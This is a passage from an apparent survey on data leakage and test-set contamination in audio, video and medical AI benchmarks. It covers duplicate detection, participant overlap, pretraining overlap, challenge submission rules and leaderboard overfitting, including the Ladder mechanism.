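Checking that no group crosses the split cannot rule out leakage between people if the group identifiers do not stand for people. Wu (2026), in *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?*, audited four public collections of babies' cries. In one, the only available group identifier is the clip's own number, so 207 clips form 207 groups and no split can divide a group. In another, the identifier stands for the device or account that uploaded the recording. An auditor should compare the number of groups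 with the number of clips before trusting a claim that no group crosses the split.

The next check is for identical files. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns each file into a short code, which is the same for identical files and changes if even one byte differs. The auditor computes the code of every file and looks for codes that occur in more than one part. This takes little time even for a large dataset, because the program reads each file once and never compares files directly.

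Wu compared the four collections by hash and file name, and removed 1,247 duplicates before splitting the data. Two collections contained the same "hungry" files, and a third had begun as a repackaging of the same source. Someone who trained on one collection and tested on another would have tested partly on the training data.

### Copies that hashing misses

After these removals, 1,496 clips remained, which Wu divided into 1,037 for training, 227 for validation and 232 for testing. No file hash occurred in more than one part. Wu then looked for copies by their sound, in three steps:

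1. A program reduced each clip to a 64-bit fingerprint of its frequency content, so that similar sounds get similar codes.
2. A pretrained speech encoder turned each clip into an embedding, and Wu searched for the nearest neighbours across the split.
3. For the candidate pairs, Wu slid one waveform along the other and measured how well they matched at each shift.

The usual measure for the last step is the normalised correlation between waveforms $x$ and $y$ at a shift of $k$ samples:

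$$r(k) = \frac{\sum_t x_t\, y_{t+k}}{\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2 \; \sum_t y_{t+k}^2}}$$

A value near 1 at $k=0$ means the two clips are the same recording, while a value near 1 at another shift means they come from one longer recording and start at different points.

In CryClass, the largest collection, 42 pairs of training and test clips had matching fingerprints. Thirteen of these pairs had the same waveform, with a correlation of about 1.000 at zero shift. Somebody had exported the recordings a second time, which changed the files' bytes but not the sound. A second collection had five pairs of excerpts from a single recording of laughter, starting one or two seconds apart. In a third collection, eight pairs matched only by fingerprint, so some of them may be false alarms.

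Wu removed 65 suspicious clips from the test sets and rescored the systems. Macro-F1 within each collection changed by between −0.072 and +0.015, and the largest drop came from removing only eight clips. Wu concludes that the copies had not systematically inflated the scores. That is probably right for these collections, but the test sets are too small to conclude much more; one had 30 clips and lost 13. None of the three methods would flag two different cries by the same baby, and no identifier reliably distinguishes individual babies, so the overlap of infants between splits is unknown.

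Similarity searches also need a threshold, and a strict one misses most altered copies. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) altered 5,000 photographs by cropping, rotating, recolouring and other edits, then compared them with the originals using embeddings from CLIP, a widely used image encoder. At a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction), they had no false alarms but found only 8 per cent of the altered copies. At 0.95 they found 16 per cent, still with almost no false alarms. They chose strict thresholds to be sure that whatever they counted was a real copy, so an audit like theirs gives a lower limit on the number of copies. An auditor who wants to clean a dataset would do better to set a looser threshold and check the extra candidates by ear or eye.

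### Reading DaiKon's participant table

For DaiKon, an outsider can't simply match identifiers, because the organisers keep their internal metadata out of the public release. The audit has to start from the published counts. Tzirakis and colleagues give the following:

| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 661 | 142 | 142 | 945 |
| Participants | 1,322 | 284 | 284 | 1,890 |

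The number of participants is exactly twice the number of conversations in every column. This would be true if 1,890 different people had each taken part once, but also if the organisers had counted a person who joined five conversations as five participants. The breakdown by gender does not show which is the case, since it adds up to the same totals and could count a woman who took part twice as two participants.

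There is a third possibility. The organisers may have counted the different people within each part and then added up the three counts. In that case the exact factor of two would be fairly good evidence against repeat participants. Suppose that ten people each took part in two conversations, and that the organisers assigned conversations to the parts at random. The probability that both conversations of one such person land in the same part is

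$$0.70^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.535$$

Each time this happened, the count for that part would fall one short of twice the number of conversations. The probability that it happened to none of the ten is $0.465^{10}$, or about 1 in 2,000. But this argument only works if the organisers counted each person once per part, and they do not state how they counted. If they counted seats, the count is always twice the number of conversations, and the table does not show whether anyone appears in more than one part.

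Tzirakis and colleagues describe the parts as balanced "at the session level" and by language, but do not state whether the split is speaker-independent. The challenge page lists conversations, hours and languages, and Hume AI's *Introducing the ACII 2026 Dyadic Contest (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (2026) gives only the overall totals. In August 2026, five of the organisers were among the six researchers who reported the overlap in VoxPopuli. The six recommended separating the parts of a benchmark by time or by metadata such as the speaker, and called this the minimum. The organisers are therefore aware of the problem, but this recommendation does not describe how they split their own data.

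A statement from the organisers that no participant appears in more than one part would be enough to rule out participant overlap. A file with 945 rows, one per conversation, would be better. Each row would give the conversation's part and a pseudonymous code for each of the two speakers. The file would contain no labels, so the test answers would stay secret. Anyone could then count the codes, compute the overlap ratio and group the conversations by connected component for cross-validation. If the organisers did not want to publish the codes, they could publish the number of different people in each part and the number who appear in more than one.

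Without such a file, a team could look for recurring faces. The release includes face embeddings from FaceNet, a network pretrained to tell people apart. There are about three per second for each speaker, and the organisers kept only frames with a face-detection confidence of at least 90 per cent. A team could average the embeddings of each speaker in each conversation and compare the averages across the parts. Checking the 284 validation averages against the 1,322 training averages takes 375,448 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

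If the method wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, it produces about 38 false matches, which could easily outnumber the real ones. Someone would have to watch the videos of the most similar pairs to check them. Comparing voices as well would help, but the released audio mixes both speakers of a conversation, so the team would have to separate them first.

A first check for leakage needs only the training and validation data. If many people appear in both, there is probably similar overlap with the test data, since the organisers seem to have drawn the validation and test data in the same way. A team should ask the organisers before running any such check, because the licence covers use for the challenge only and the participants may not have expected strangers to run face recognition on them.

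The organisers' baselines offer limited evidence of how much recurring faces would matter. The video-only baseline uses only FaceNet embeddings, which contain a lot of information about identity. It reaches a CCC of 0.26 on Rapport, against 0.68 for audio, and a macro-F1 of 0.51 on Turn-Taking, about the same as guessing. If faces do recur across the parts, this simple model gained little from recognising them. A stronger model might gain more, and identity information in voices could affect the audio scores.

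### Probes and useless inputs

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something other than the task's label from the features a system uses. To look for speaker information, an auditor freezes the encoder, trains a linear classifier to identify the speaker from half of each person's clips, and tests it on the other half. A site probe works the same way, with the clinic or room as the label.

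Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on 6,756 scans of tumour tissue, using two pretrained encoders, CONCH and TITAN. The patient probe identified the right patient for 14.0 per cent of the held-out scans with CONCH and 20.3 per cent with TITAN, compared with about 0.3 per cent by guessing. The hospital probe had an AUROC of 0.955 with CONCH and 0.980 with TITAN. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a scan from a given hospital above one from elsewhere, and guessing gives 0.5. The embeddings evidently contain much information about the laboratory that stained and scanned the tissue.

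Whether a system uses this information is another matter, as the frozen encoders in Yeh and colleagues' depression experiment showed.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest probing models whose developers keep their training data secret. If a probe can recover a patient's identity from the features, they treat that as a sign that the model trained on the patient's data. This seems wrong, because face-recognition networks can tell apart people who were never in their training data, and speech encoders do much the same with voices. A successful probe means that an overlap could do harm, but it is hardly evidence that an overlap exists.

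The check that takes the most work is to give a model an input that should not be enough to produce the right answer. Pešán and colleagues did this with a lookup table of sentences, and Watawana and colleagues did it with an interviewer-only model. The organisers of DCASE (2026), a challenge series on recognising sounds, write that current audio-language models, which answer written questions about recordings, reach high accuracy on audio benchmarks even when silence replaces the recording. The models can evidently work out many answers from the wording of the questions. The organisers therefore built one task around questions that nobody should be able to answer without listening.

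Lebryk and colleagues ran a similar test on speech recognisers. They silenced the spoken numbers in recordings from well-known test sets and counted how often a model still wrote the exact number. The best models did so for about 40 per cent of the numbers in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Because a number can often be guessed from the rest of the sentence, they ran the same test on new audiobook recordings by people who had only recently started recording. The models did only slightly worse on those, so most of the 40 per cent probably comes from context. A useless-input score is hard to interpret without this kind of comparison.

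### Ampe-DB: an audit before release

Ampe is a Ghanaian game in which two players jump, clap and land with one leg forward. Biney and Aboah (2026), in *Ampe-DB*, present 637 short video clips of the game, in which 15 people play in 11 different pairings. The task is to tell which of four combinations of legs the players chose. Before they published any scores, Biney and Aboah checked their own split in several ways:

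1. They built one master list that links each clip to its label, its players and its hash, and fixed it before running the final experiments.
2. They computed the hash of each video file and found 557 different hashes, so 80 of the 637 clips are surplus copies.
3. They kept the copies in the dataset but forced all clips with the same hash into the same part.
4. They built a fixed split, a set of four folds that hold out whole pairs of players, and a further test that holds out one player at a time.
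5. For every fold, they checked that no hash crossed the split and that the held-out pair or player was absent from both training and validation.

At the end they ran 35 integrity checks on the whole package, and all of them passed.

Step 3 matters more than one would expect from the number of copies. If each surplus clip duplicates one other clip, a random split that puts 80 per cent of clips in training separates a given pair with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. About 25 test clips would then have had an exact copy in the training data.

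The results show that a clean hash check guarantees little. One baseline used features from a network pretrained on ordinary video, and another used only the positions of the players' joints. The table gives their macro-F1 scores for the four classes.

| Test | Video | Joint positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, no copies across parts | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| New pairs of players | 0.418 | 0.811 |
| New individual players | 0.384 | 0.839 |

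The two systems look equally good on the fixed split, but the video system loses more than half its score on new pairs. Smaller training sets can't explain this, because the joint-position system used the same folds and lost much less. A more likely reason is that the video model recognised people, clothes or backgrounds. Two of the 15 players appear only in clips with both right legs forward, so recognising either of them is enough to predict the label.

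Biney and Aboah acknowledge gaps in their audit. They could not reliably match every clip to a recording session, so they did not test on new sessions. Only six players appear in all four classes, so their test on new players covers only those six. Their method leaves at least one more gap because they searched for copies by exact hash, which would miss a clip exported twice with different settings, as it missed the re-exported cries in Wu's collections. The audited dataset has 623 clips at 30 frames per second, 12 at 24 and 2 at 60, so not all files went through the same steps, and a similarity search would be worthwhile.

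### Pathology slides and public archives

All these checks compare the parts of one dataset. Many systems now start from a pretrained model, whose training data may include test material however carefully the organisers drew the split. To find this kind of leakage, the auditor has to compare the test set with that training data.

Zhang and colleagues did this for models that answer questions about scans of tissue slides. Most of the public training collections and benchmarks in this field draw on one archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The label of every TCGA slide contains codes for the hospital that supplied the tissue, the patient and the slide, so overlap is easy to compute. Zhang and colleagues call a test slide patient-leaked if the training data include any slide from the same patient, institution-leaked if the patient is new but the hospital is not, and clean otherwise.

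WSI-Bench, one of the training collections, includes 92.3 per cent of the patients in the SlideBench-VQA-TCGA benchmark and 100 per cent of those in the WSI-VQA test set. WSI-Bench also has its own test part, and 83.1 per cent of the patients in it are also in the training part. The table gives percentages for some combinations where the two levels differ.

| Training data | Test set | Patients in training | Hospitals in training |
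|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA, training part | WSI-VQA test | 0 | 100 |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA test | 66.3 | 94.7 |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0 | 85.5 |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0 | 11.0 |

WSI-VQA separates patients correctly, but every test patient comes from a hospital that is also in the training data. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a flaw, which it is only if the score is supposed to describe performance at a new hospital, as their paper assumes. Any split that assigns patients at random should also be expected to have a hospital overlap near 100 per cent, since a single training patient from a hospital is enough for that hospital to count as shared.

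Zhang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the overlap raised scores. The weaker one compares published models. The model with the best score on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, 89.6 per cent, had 92.3 per cent of the test patients in its training data. But SlideChat scored 81.2 per cent with no patient overlap, almost the same as WSI-LLaVA, which scored 82.5 per cent with 92.3 per cent overlap. PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5 per cent with 94.3 per cent overlap. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison provides very little evidence about leakage.

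The better evidence comes from one model, WSI-LLaVA, on one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared its accuracy on slides from patients in its training data with its accuracy on clean slides. The number of test items is in brackets, and the last column is the standard error of the gap, calculated from those numbers assuming the items are independent.

| Subset | Patient in training | Clean | Gap | Standard error |
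|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8 (78) | 64.3 (14) | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4 (190) | 61.1 (36) | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9 (325) | 62.1 (58) | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8 (233) | 61.4 (44) | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Every gap is smaller than its standard error. Zhang and colleagues admit that they have too few clean items to estimate the gap precisely, but they argue that its consistent direction across "four independent subsets" is a reliable signal. The subsets do not seem to be independent. The combined row includes the endometrial items, and its 58 clean items and 36 correct answers are the sums of the microscopy row (14 items, 9 correct) and the diagnosis row (44 items, 27 correct). So the four rows are probably the same 58 clean items divided in different ways. At its accuracy for familiar patients, the model would have answered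 about 38 of them correctly, two more than it did.

The comparison can't measure the effect of the overlap, so it doesn't show that the overlap is harmless. A convincing test would train the same model twice, with and without the overlapping patients, and compare the two versions on the same slides. Weck and Serra did roughly this with duplicate sound effects, but it takes much more computation than calculating overlap ratios. The overlap ratios are the useful part of the paper for readers of published scores, because they show that tests called "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no training on the benchmark, often used patients that the model had trained on.

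### Images, speech and emotion data in pretraining

A year earlier, Ramos and colleagues had searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images that many models train on, for pictures from standard test sets. They found 10.67 per cent of the OpenImages test pictures, 4.64 per cent of ImageNet's validation and test pictures, and 1.81 per cent of Flickr30k, counting near-identical copies. A model trained on LAION correctly classified 67.65 per cent of the ImageNet validation pictures that had a near-identical copy in LAION, against 53.54 per cent of those that didn't.

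The 14.1-point gap applies to about 4.6 per cent of the pictures, so it raised the total score by only about 0.6 points (0.046 × 14.1). Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because pictures that circulate widely may be more typical of their class and easier to classify, even for a model that had never trained on them.

Leakage can also lower a score. ImageNet's training and validation sets share 789 identical pictures, 778 of which have different labels in the two sets. A standard network got only 29 per cent of those 778 right, because it had learned the training label. Wu found similar conflicts in the recordings of babies' cries, where 349 groups of identical recordings had different labels in different collections, usually because one collection gave hunger as the cause and another did not. An auditor who finds duplicates should therefore compare their labels before deciding whether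 they raised or lowered the score.

For speech, the best evidence comes from *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025). Many new speech recognisers include a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, and Project Gutenberg and Wikipedia are common sources of that text. LibriSpeech takes its text from Project Gutenberg books, and much of Common Voice, another test collection, consists of sentences from Wikipedia. The Pile, a public text collection for training language models, contained 6,873 of the 11,126 evaluation sentences in LibriSpeech and 10,388 of the 32,796 in the English part of Common Voice.

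To see whether the leakage matters, they first compared the probabilities that existing models assigned to leaked and non-leaked sentences. The models gave the leaked sentences slightly higher probabilities. But so did a simple word-statistics model trained on neither group, so the leaked sentences were just easier to predict. The same objection applies to any audit that compares leaked with clean items, including the audits of the slides and the web images.

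Tseng and colleagues then trained language models from scratch, with and without 82 of the books that contain test sentences, and kept everything else the same. The models trained on the books gave higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, and doubling or quadrupling the other training text did not weaken the effect. But when they built speech recognisers on top of the largest models, the error rates hardly changed. On one standard test set, the share of wrong words in the leaked sentences fell from 3.94 per cent without the books to 3.50 per cent with them. In sentences that neither model had trained on, it fell from 3.96 to 3.61 per cent, so most of the improvement did not come from the leak. Recognisers work from recordings of the words, which probably leaves little room for memorised text to help. Tasks in which the recording determines the answer less clearly, such as recognising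 emotions, may be more vulnerable.

Audits of emotion data inside pretrained models are much less developed. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark of emotion recognition with speech language models, reports that the released training data for one such model, Audio Flamingo 3, include IEMOCAP and MELD, two of the most common test collections. The developers of another, Qwen2-Audio, have not disclosed its training data, so nobody can compute an overlap ratio. Overlap is especially hard to avoid with IEMOCAP because researchers usually hold out each of its five sessions in turn. Every clip is therefore a test clip at some point, and a model trained on the collection has no unseen clips left.

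When developers keep their training data secret, an auditor can still look for behaviour that only adaptation to the test set would explain. Lebryk and colleagues used the many errors in VoxPopuli's official transcripts. For example, the transcripts usually omit the opening words "thank you, Mr President", although these are clearly audible, so a model that transcribes the audio faithfully should include them. Lebryk and colleagues ran four recognisers on the test clips, treated a transcript as wrong wherever all four differed from it in the same way, and collected 1,113 errors. Human annotations confirmed 93 per cent of a sample of these errors.

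Of 11 recognisers, the six with the lowest official error rates (5.4 to 5.8 per cent) reproduced 18 to 30 per cent of these errors, while those with error rates of 6.5 per cent or more reproduced at most 10 per cent. The errors affect about 3 per cent of all words, so reproducing 30 per cent of them instead of 10 lowers a model's official error rate by about 0.6 points, which is nearly the whole gap between the two groups.

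The cause is unclear. Lebryk and colleagues found that speaker overlap does not explain it, because the six models reproduced 22 per cent of the errors for speakers in the training part and 26 per cent for the others. The effect was strong with synthetic copies of the test speakers' voices and weaker with synthetic copies of the voices of people who spoke in the same parliament in June 2026, after all the models had finished training. So the models had learned something specific to the test recordings. The developers may have trained on those recordings or repeatedly chosen the model versions that scored best on them.

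New recordings are the most reliable protection against these problems. DaiKon's recordings came out in April and May 2026, while FaceNet and Whisper, the two encoders behind the released features, are years older. Lebryk and colleagues used 450 clips from the same collection as a control because they were new. According to the challenge page, however, the data are part of a larger corpus, and the page directs enquiries about Hume AI's two-channel recordings to a sales form. A company that obtained that corpus could have trained a model on other conversations by the same people, or even on the test conversations.

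Organisers can ask entrants to name every pretrained model they use, with its release date and known training data. Zhang and colleagues would also require the overlap ratios for each training collection and separate scores for clean and overlapping test items. Entrants could not supply these for a model with secret training data, but the organisers could at least mark such entries in the ranking.

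## Hidden test labels and limits on submissions

A clean split and fresh recordings protect a test set only while nobody outside the organising team knows the test labels. Teams can learn something about these labels without seeing the label file, either by annotating the test recordings themselves or by submitting many sets of predictions and comparing their scores. Most rules about test sets are meant to block one of these routes.

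### The rules of six challenges

Earlier sections introduced the series that AVEC 2019, MuSe 2020, MultiMediate 2026 and MER 2026 belong to. MMAC 2026, held at the same conference as DaiKon, is a challenge on emotion across languages and signals. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (Liao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sixth challenge discussed here, in which systems identify and transcribe speech in 16 Chinese dialects.

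| Challenge | What teams receive | Rules on labelling and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2019 | Test recordings a few weeks before the end | Five trials per task; no human intervention on the test data |
| MuSe 2020 | Test recordings along with the training data | Five trials per task; no human intervention on the test data |
| MultiMediate 2026 | Test recordings two weeks before the deadline | Five runs on the main task, three a month on older tasks; no manual annotation; public code |
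| MER 2026 | In three of the four tracks, a list of items that includes the test items | Predictions for every item on the list |
| MMAC 2026 | A special version of a public dataset | Disqualification for using the full version |
| ChinaVoices 2026 | The audio of one of two test sets | No training on either set; organisers run the leading systems on the second |

Releasing the test recordings late leaves teams little time to label them by hand. MuSe teams received them with the rest of the data, so that challenge depended on its ban on hand labelling. Organisers can partly check such a ban by running a team's code, which MultiMediate 2026 requires teams to publish. If the code produces the submitted predictions from the test recordings, nobody typed them in. But this check would miss a team that privately labelled fifty test clips and used them to choose between two versions of its system.

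Lian and colleagues instead make hand labelling laborious. In the 2025 edition of MER, teams had to name emotions for 20,000 clips, of which 1,200 formed the test set. A team that didn't know which clips counted would have had to label all 20,000 to be sure of covering them. The organisers also want to prevent what they call "result exhaustion", which seems to mean trying out answers until the score rises. If a team changes its answer for one clip and resubmits, that clip has only a 6 per cent chance of being in the test set, so the team usually learns very little.

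The 2026 test answers for this track came from the same 20,000 clips. The organisers merged the predictions of the best 2025 teams into a list of candidate labels for each clip, drew 1,000 clips at random, and had three annotators check each one in two rounds. This saves a lot of work, but an emotion that none of those teams proposed is unlikely to appear among the answers, which favours systems that resemble last year's best systems. Teams that entered in 2025 have also had these clips for a year.

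MMAC 2026 has the weakest technical protection, because the answers to its test set are already public in the full DIEM-A dataset. Teams must apply for a separate challenge version. The organisers disqualify any team that applies for or uses the full dataset, and bar anyone who received it in the past. They can compare team lists with the record of who obtained the dataset, but they can't detect a copy passed on by a colleague. The rule also covers people, not models, so a team could unknowingly use an encoder trained on the full dataset.

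ChinaVoices has the strongest protection, because no team receives the hidden test set. The leaderboard shows scores on a public set with about seven hours of speech per dialect. The organisers then run the leading systems themselves on the hidden set, which has about ten hours per dialect from other speakers. The three best systems for identifying dialects scored 83.2, 78.5 and 73.4 per cent on the public set and 79.8, 73.1 and 69.5 per cent on the hidden one. The three best transcription systems did slightly better on the hidden set, and the order of the top three stayed the same in both tasks.

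Liao and colleagues caution that the two sets may differ in difficulty, so the lower identification scores need not come from overuse of the public set. One should also expect some drop when the three best systems on one set are tested on another, because they ranked highest partly through luck. This protection requires the organisers to get other people's systems running, which is probably why they do so only for the leaders.

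### When a model does the labelling

A ban on manual annotation doesn't obviously cover a large multimodal model, which can propose labels for test videos. MultiMediate 2026 forbids teams to "manually annotate" test data. AVEC 2019 and MuSe 2020 required a "fully automatic process", and a model's labels are fully automatic. ChinaVoices has stricter rules, which forbid pseudo-labelling (training on labels that a model has given to recordings) and building training data aimed at the test sets.

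A team can submit a large model's answers as its own predictions if the rules allow the model. But if it uses those answers to choose among its own systems, it can estimate their test scores as often as it likes, which gets around the limit on submissions. How well this works depends on how often the model is right. In one MER 2026 track, systems predict which of two descriptions of an emotion people prefer. Qwen2.5-Omni, a public multimodal model, was right on 78.9 per cent of the test items without any training for the task.

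Suppose that a team's system is right with probability $a$, the labelling model with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,a$$

With $q = 0.789$, a system with a true accuracy of 70 per cent agrees with the model on 61.6 per cent of items, and one with 80 per cent agrees on 67.3 per cent. The ten-point difference shrinks to about six, but the better system still scores higher on average, and the team can repeat the comparison any number of times. The assumption of independence fails if the team's system is built on the labelling model, and the private scoreboard then favours systems that copy the model's mistakes.

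DaiKon is more exposed, because its Rapport labels were produced by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model that anyone can download. A team could transcribe the test conversations, give the model a similar prompt, and probably come fairly close to the hidden labels. The five days between the release of the test set and the deadline make it harder to label the conversations by ear, but they are enough time for a program to do it.

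A rule covering these cases would forbid teams from using any test-item labels, whether made by people or models, to train or choose a system. Organisers could partly check compliance by retraining a winning system from its code on a machine that doesn't have the test recordings.

### What repeated scoring does to the best score

A team also learns about the test set from its scores. On a test set of 47 interviews with one yes-or-no answer each, as in DAIC-WOZ, the measured accuracy of a system whose true accuracy is 75 per cent has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/47}$, or 6.3 percentage points.

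Now suppose that the team has $k$ systems, each with a true accuracy of exactly 75 per cent, whose scores vary independently, and that it reports the highest score. The expected result is approximately

$$E[\text{best}] = p + c_k \cdot SE$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy and $c_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. The last column of the table uses the same formula for systems whose scores have a correlation of 0.9.

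| Systems scored | $c_k$ | Expected best score, independent | Expected best score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 86.8 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90.8 | 80.0 |

So the best of five independent systems should score about 7 points too high and the best of 20 about 12, although none is better than any other. (The normal curve is an approximation and overstates the last rows by up to a point.)

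Picking the highest-scoring system raises the score less when the systems are correlated. A team usually compares variants of one system, which succeed and fail on the same interviews. If the 47 people's interviews happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and picking the highest adds nothing to that shared rise. Only a share $1-r$ of the variance differs between systems with correlation $r$, so the gain from picking is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, which is 0.32 for a correlation of 0.9. The shared error remains in the final score, so the selected system's score can still be 6 points too high or too low because of the particular 47 people, on top of the gain from selection.

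Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, trained the same speech classifier for DAIC-WOZ with six different seeds. Its macro-F1 on 45 test interviews averaged 0.506, with a standard deviation of 0.034. They did not pick the best seed, but someone who did would expect to score about 0.043 above the average, because the best of six normally distributed scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that gain could be real, since training runs can differ in quality.

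For small test sets, then, a limit of five submissions is not strict enough to prevent an inflated best score. The size of the test set matters more than the limit. With 2,000 independent test items, the best of five scores would be only 1.1 points too high, and the best of 20 only 1.8. The inflation depends on the effective sample size, as standard errors do, so it would be much larger with 2,000 clips from 40 people.

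A monthly limit can also add up to many submissions. MultiMediate 2026 allows three runs a month on its older tasks. A team that used them all for a year would have 36 scores, and its best one would be about 2.1 standard errors too high, compared with 1.2 if the limit were five runs in total. Limits per team also don't restrict the number of teams. If 20 equally good teams each submit once, the winner's score is the highest of 20, so it also tends to be too high.

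A team can inflate its test score more by combining its submissions than by picking the best one. Suppose a program submits 100 files of random yes-or-no answers for the 47 interviews, without using any of the recordings. About half the files score above 50 per cent, and those files average about 56 per cent. The program then takes a majority vote among them on each interview. Because each of these files is right slightly more often than wrong, the vote is right for about 79 per cent of the interviews. The best single file would reach only about 68 per cent.

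### The Ladder

In 2015, the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard that defends against such strategies by publishing less. They called it the Ladder. The organiser fixes a step size, for example 5 percentage points, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the score privately.
2. Compare it with the best score published so far for that team.
3. If the new score is higher by more than the step size, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it.
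4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With 47 interviews, a team's first five submissions might look like this:

| Submission | Correct answers | Private score | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 70.2 | 70 |
| 2 | 34 | 72.3 | 70 |
| 3 | 36 | 76.6 | 75 |
| 4 | 37 | 78.7 | 75 |
| 5 | 38 | 80.9 | 80 |

Submissions 2 and 4 both did better than the one before, but the team learns only that neither improved by enough. The same rule withholds scores that the random-answer program relies on. Once its published score is 60 per cent, it needs more than 65 to get a new number, which about one random file in fifty achieves. It can no longer identify which of the other 49 were slightly better than chance, and it needed those files for its vote.

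The step size is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also gave a version that sets it from the data. For each interview, the organiser records +1 if only the new submission is right, −1 if only the previous best submission is right, and 0 otherwise. The new score counts if the average of these values exceeds their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of interviews.

Suppose two systems disagree on ten of the 47 interviews and the new one is right on six of them. Its lead is 2/47, or 4.3 points, which is below the threshold of 6.7, so the leaderboard does not change. If it is right on seven of the ten, its lead is 8.5 points, which is above the threshold of 6.6, and the team sees a new score. The test is still lenient, since a variant that is no better would pass it about one time in six.

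Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score stays close to the true accuracy of the best system so far, even if the team chooses each submission in response to earlier scores. Their error bound grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, but it also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test items. For 47 interviews, the second factor alone is 0.28, and a margin of about 28 percentage points is too wide to be useful. The rule can still slow down a team that tries to raise its score on a small test set through repeated submissions, but the guarantee becomes meaningful only with many thousands of test items.

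The Ladder also has a drawback for honest teams. Most real improvements are small, and a team that makes three in a row may get no sign that any of them worked. The team has to judge them on its validation data instead, which is arguably the right way to make such decisions.

### What happens to the labels after the challenge

When a challenge ends, its organisers must decide whether to release the test labels. The MuSe 2020 organisers promised to do so. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) describes a series that ran from 2019 to 2023. Its organisers kept the test labels secret until the series was over, then released them.

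MER turns old test sets into training data. Its 2026 track on the listener's feelings has 9,395 labelled training clips, the sum of the 7,369 training and 2,026 test clips in the corresponding 2025 track. This makes use of all the labelled data, but the organisers need new test data every year. MultiMediate keeps the test labels of its older tasks secret and still scores submissions, so someone has to maintain a server for years.

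Releasing the test labels lets anyone score a new system, but it also lets them use the test set to choose between models, as some researchers did when picking training checkpoints on CREMA-D. If the labels stay secret after the challenge, later researchers tend to evaluate on the validation set instead, a habit that lasted a long time with DAIC-WOZ.

The AVEC organisers first used DAIC-WOZ in 2016. The official split has 107 interviews for training, 35 for validation and 47 for testing. Valstar and colleagues published the distribution of depression scores for the training and validation parts only. The *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, documentation from USC's Institute for Creative Technologies, which distributes the recordings, lists a test file for the 2017 challenge that contains only participant numbers and gender.

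Researchers therefore reported validation scores. *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020) states that the distribution of the test data is hidden because of the competition. Feng and Chaspari (2022), in *A Knowledge-Driven Vowel-Based Approach of Depression Classification from Speech Using Data Augmentation*, wrote that the test labels were not publicly known, and compared their system with earlier ones on the 35 validation interviews.

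The test labels were eventually released, but the exact date is unclear. *Data Splits Overview* (the-obstacle-is-the-way, 2026), part of an independent software project, describes a second test file that contains each person's total questionnaire score and yes-or-no label but not the answers to the eight questions. The project's *DAIC-WOZ Dataset Schema* lists this file among the downloads but elsewhere marks it "if available", so some copies of the dataset may lack it. Together with the official documentation, these pages place the release between 2017 and the start of January 2026.

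Statements in papers don't narrow the interval much. Feng and Chaspari cite the 2016 challenge for their remark, so they may have repeated its rule without looking for a newer file. *Explainable Depression Detection using Masked Hard Instance Mining* (2025) also reports that the official test set has no labels. But that paper predicts the answer to a single question, which the second test file doesn't contain, so the remark is correct for that task whether or not the totals were already out. The extended corpus, E-DAIC, causes less confusion because USC ICT's *E DAIC Manual* lists depression scores in the files for all three parts.

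Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, reviewed 66 studies that estimate depression severity from DAIC-WOZ. Of these, 20 report a score on a held-out test set, and the others report only validation scores.

Some recent papers do use the official test set. *DepFlow* (2026) reserves it for the final evaluation. Kang and colleagues report both scores but treat the validation score as the main one, because earlier systems reported it. Their results show the effect of tuning on about 33 people. Their best system combines a model of the participant's words with a model of the timing of the conversation. They searched for the weights of three models in steps of 0.1 and for the decision threshold in steps of 0.05, a total of 1,254 combinations. The best combination had a macro-F1 of 0.804 on the validation set and 0.669 on the test set.

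They also tried the two useful models with equal weights, tuning only the threshold, and got 0.738 on validation and 0.650 on test. Tuning the weights therefore gained 6.6 points on the validation interviews and 1.9 points on the test interviews. With 45 test people, the 95 per cent interval around 0.669 runs from 0.509 to 0.806, and a gap between validation and test scores could come partly from a harder group of people. But the smaller gain on the test set would be expected if most of the improvement was specific to the 33 validation people. Differences in validation scores between papers on this dataset largely reflect how thoroughly each team searched for good settings.

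### Whether reuse wears out a test set

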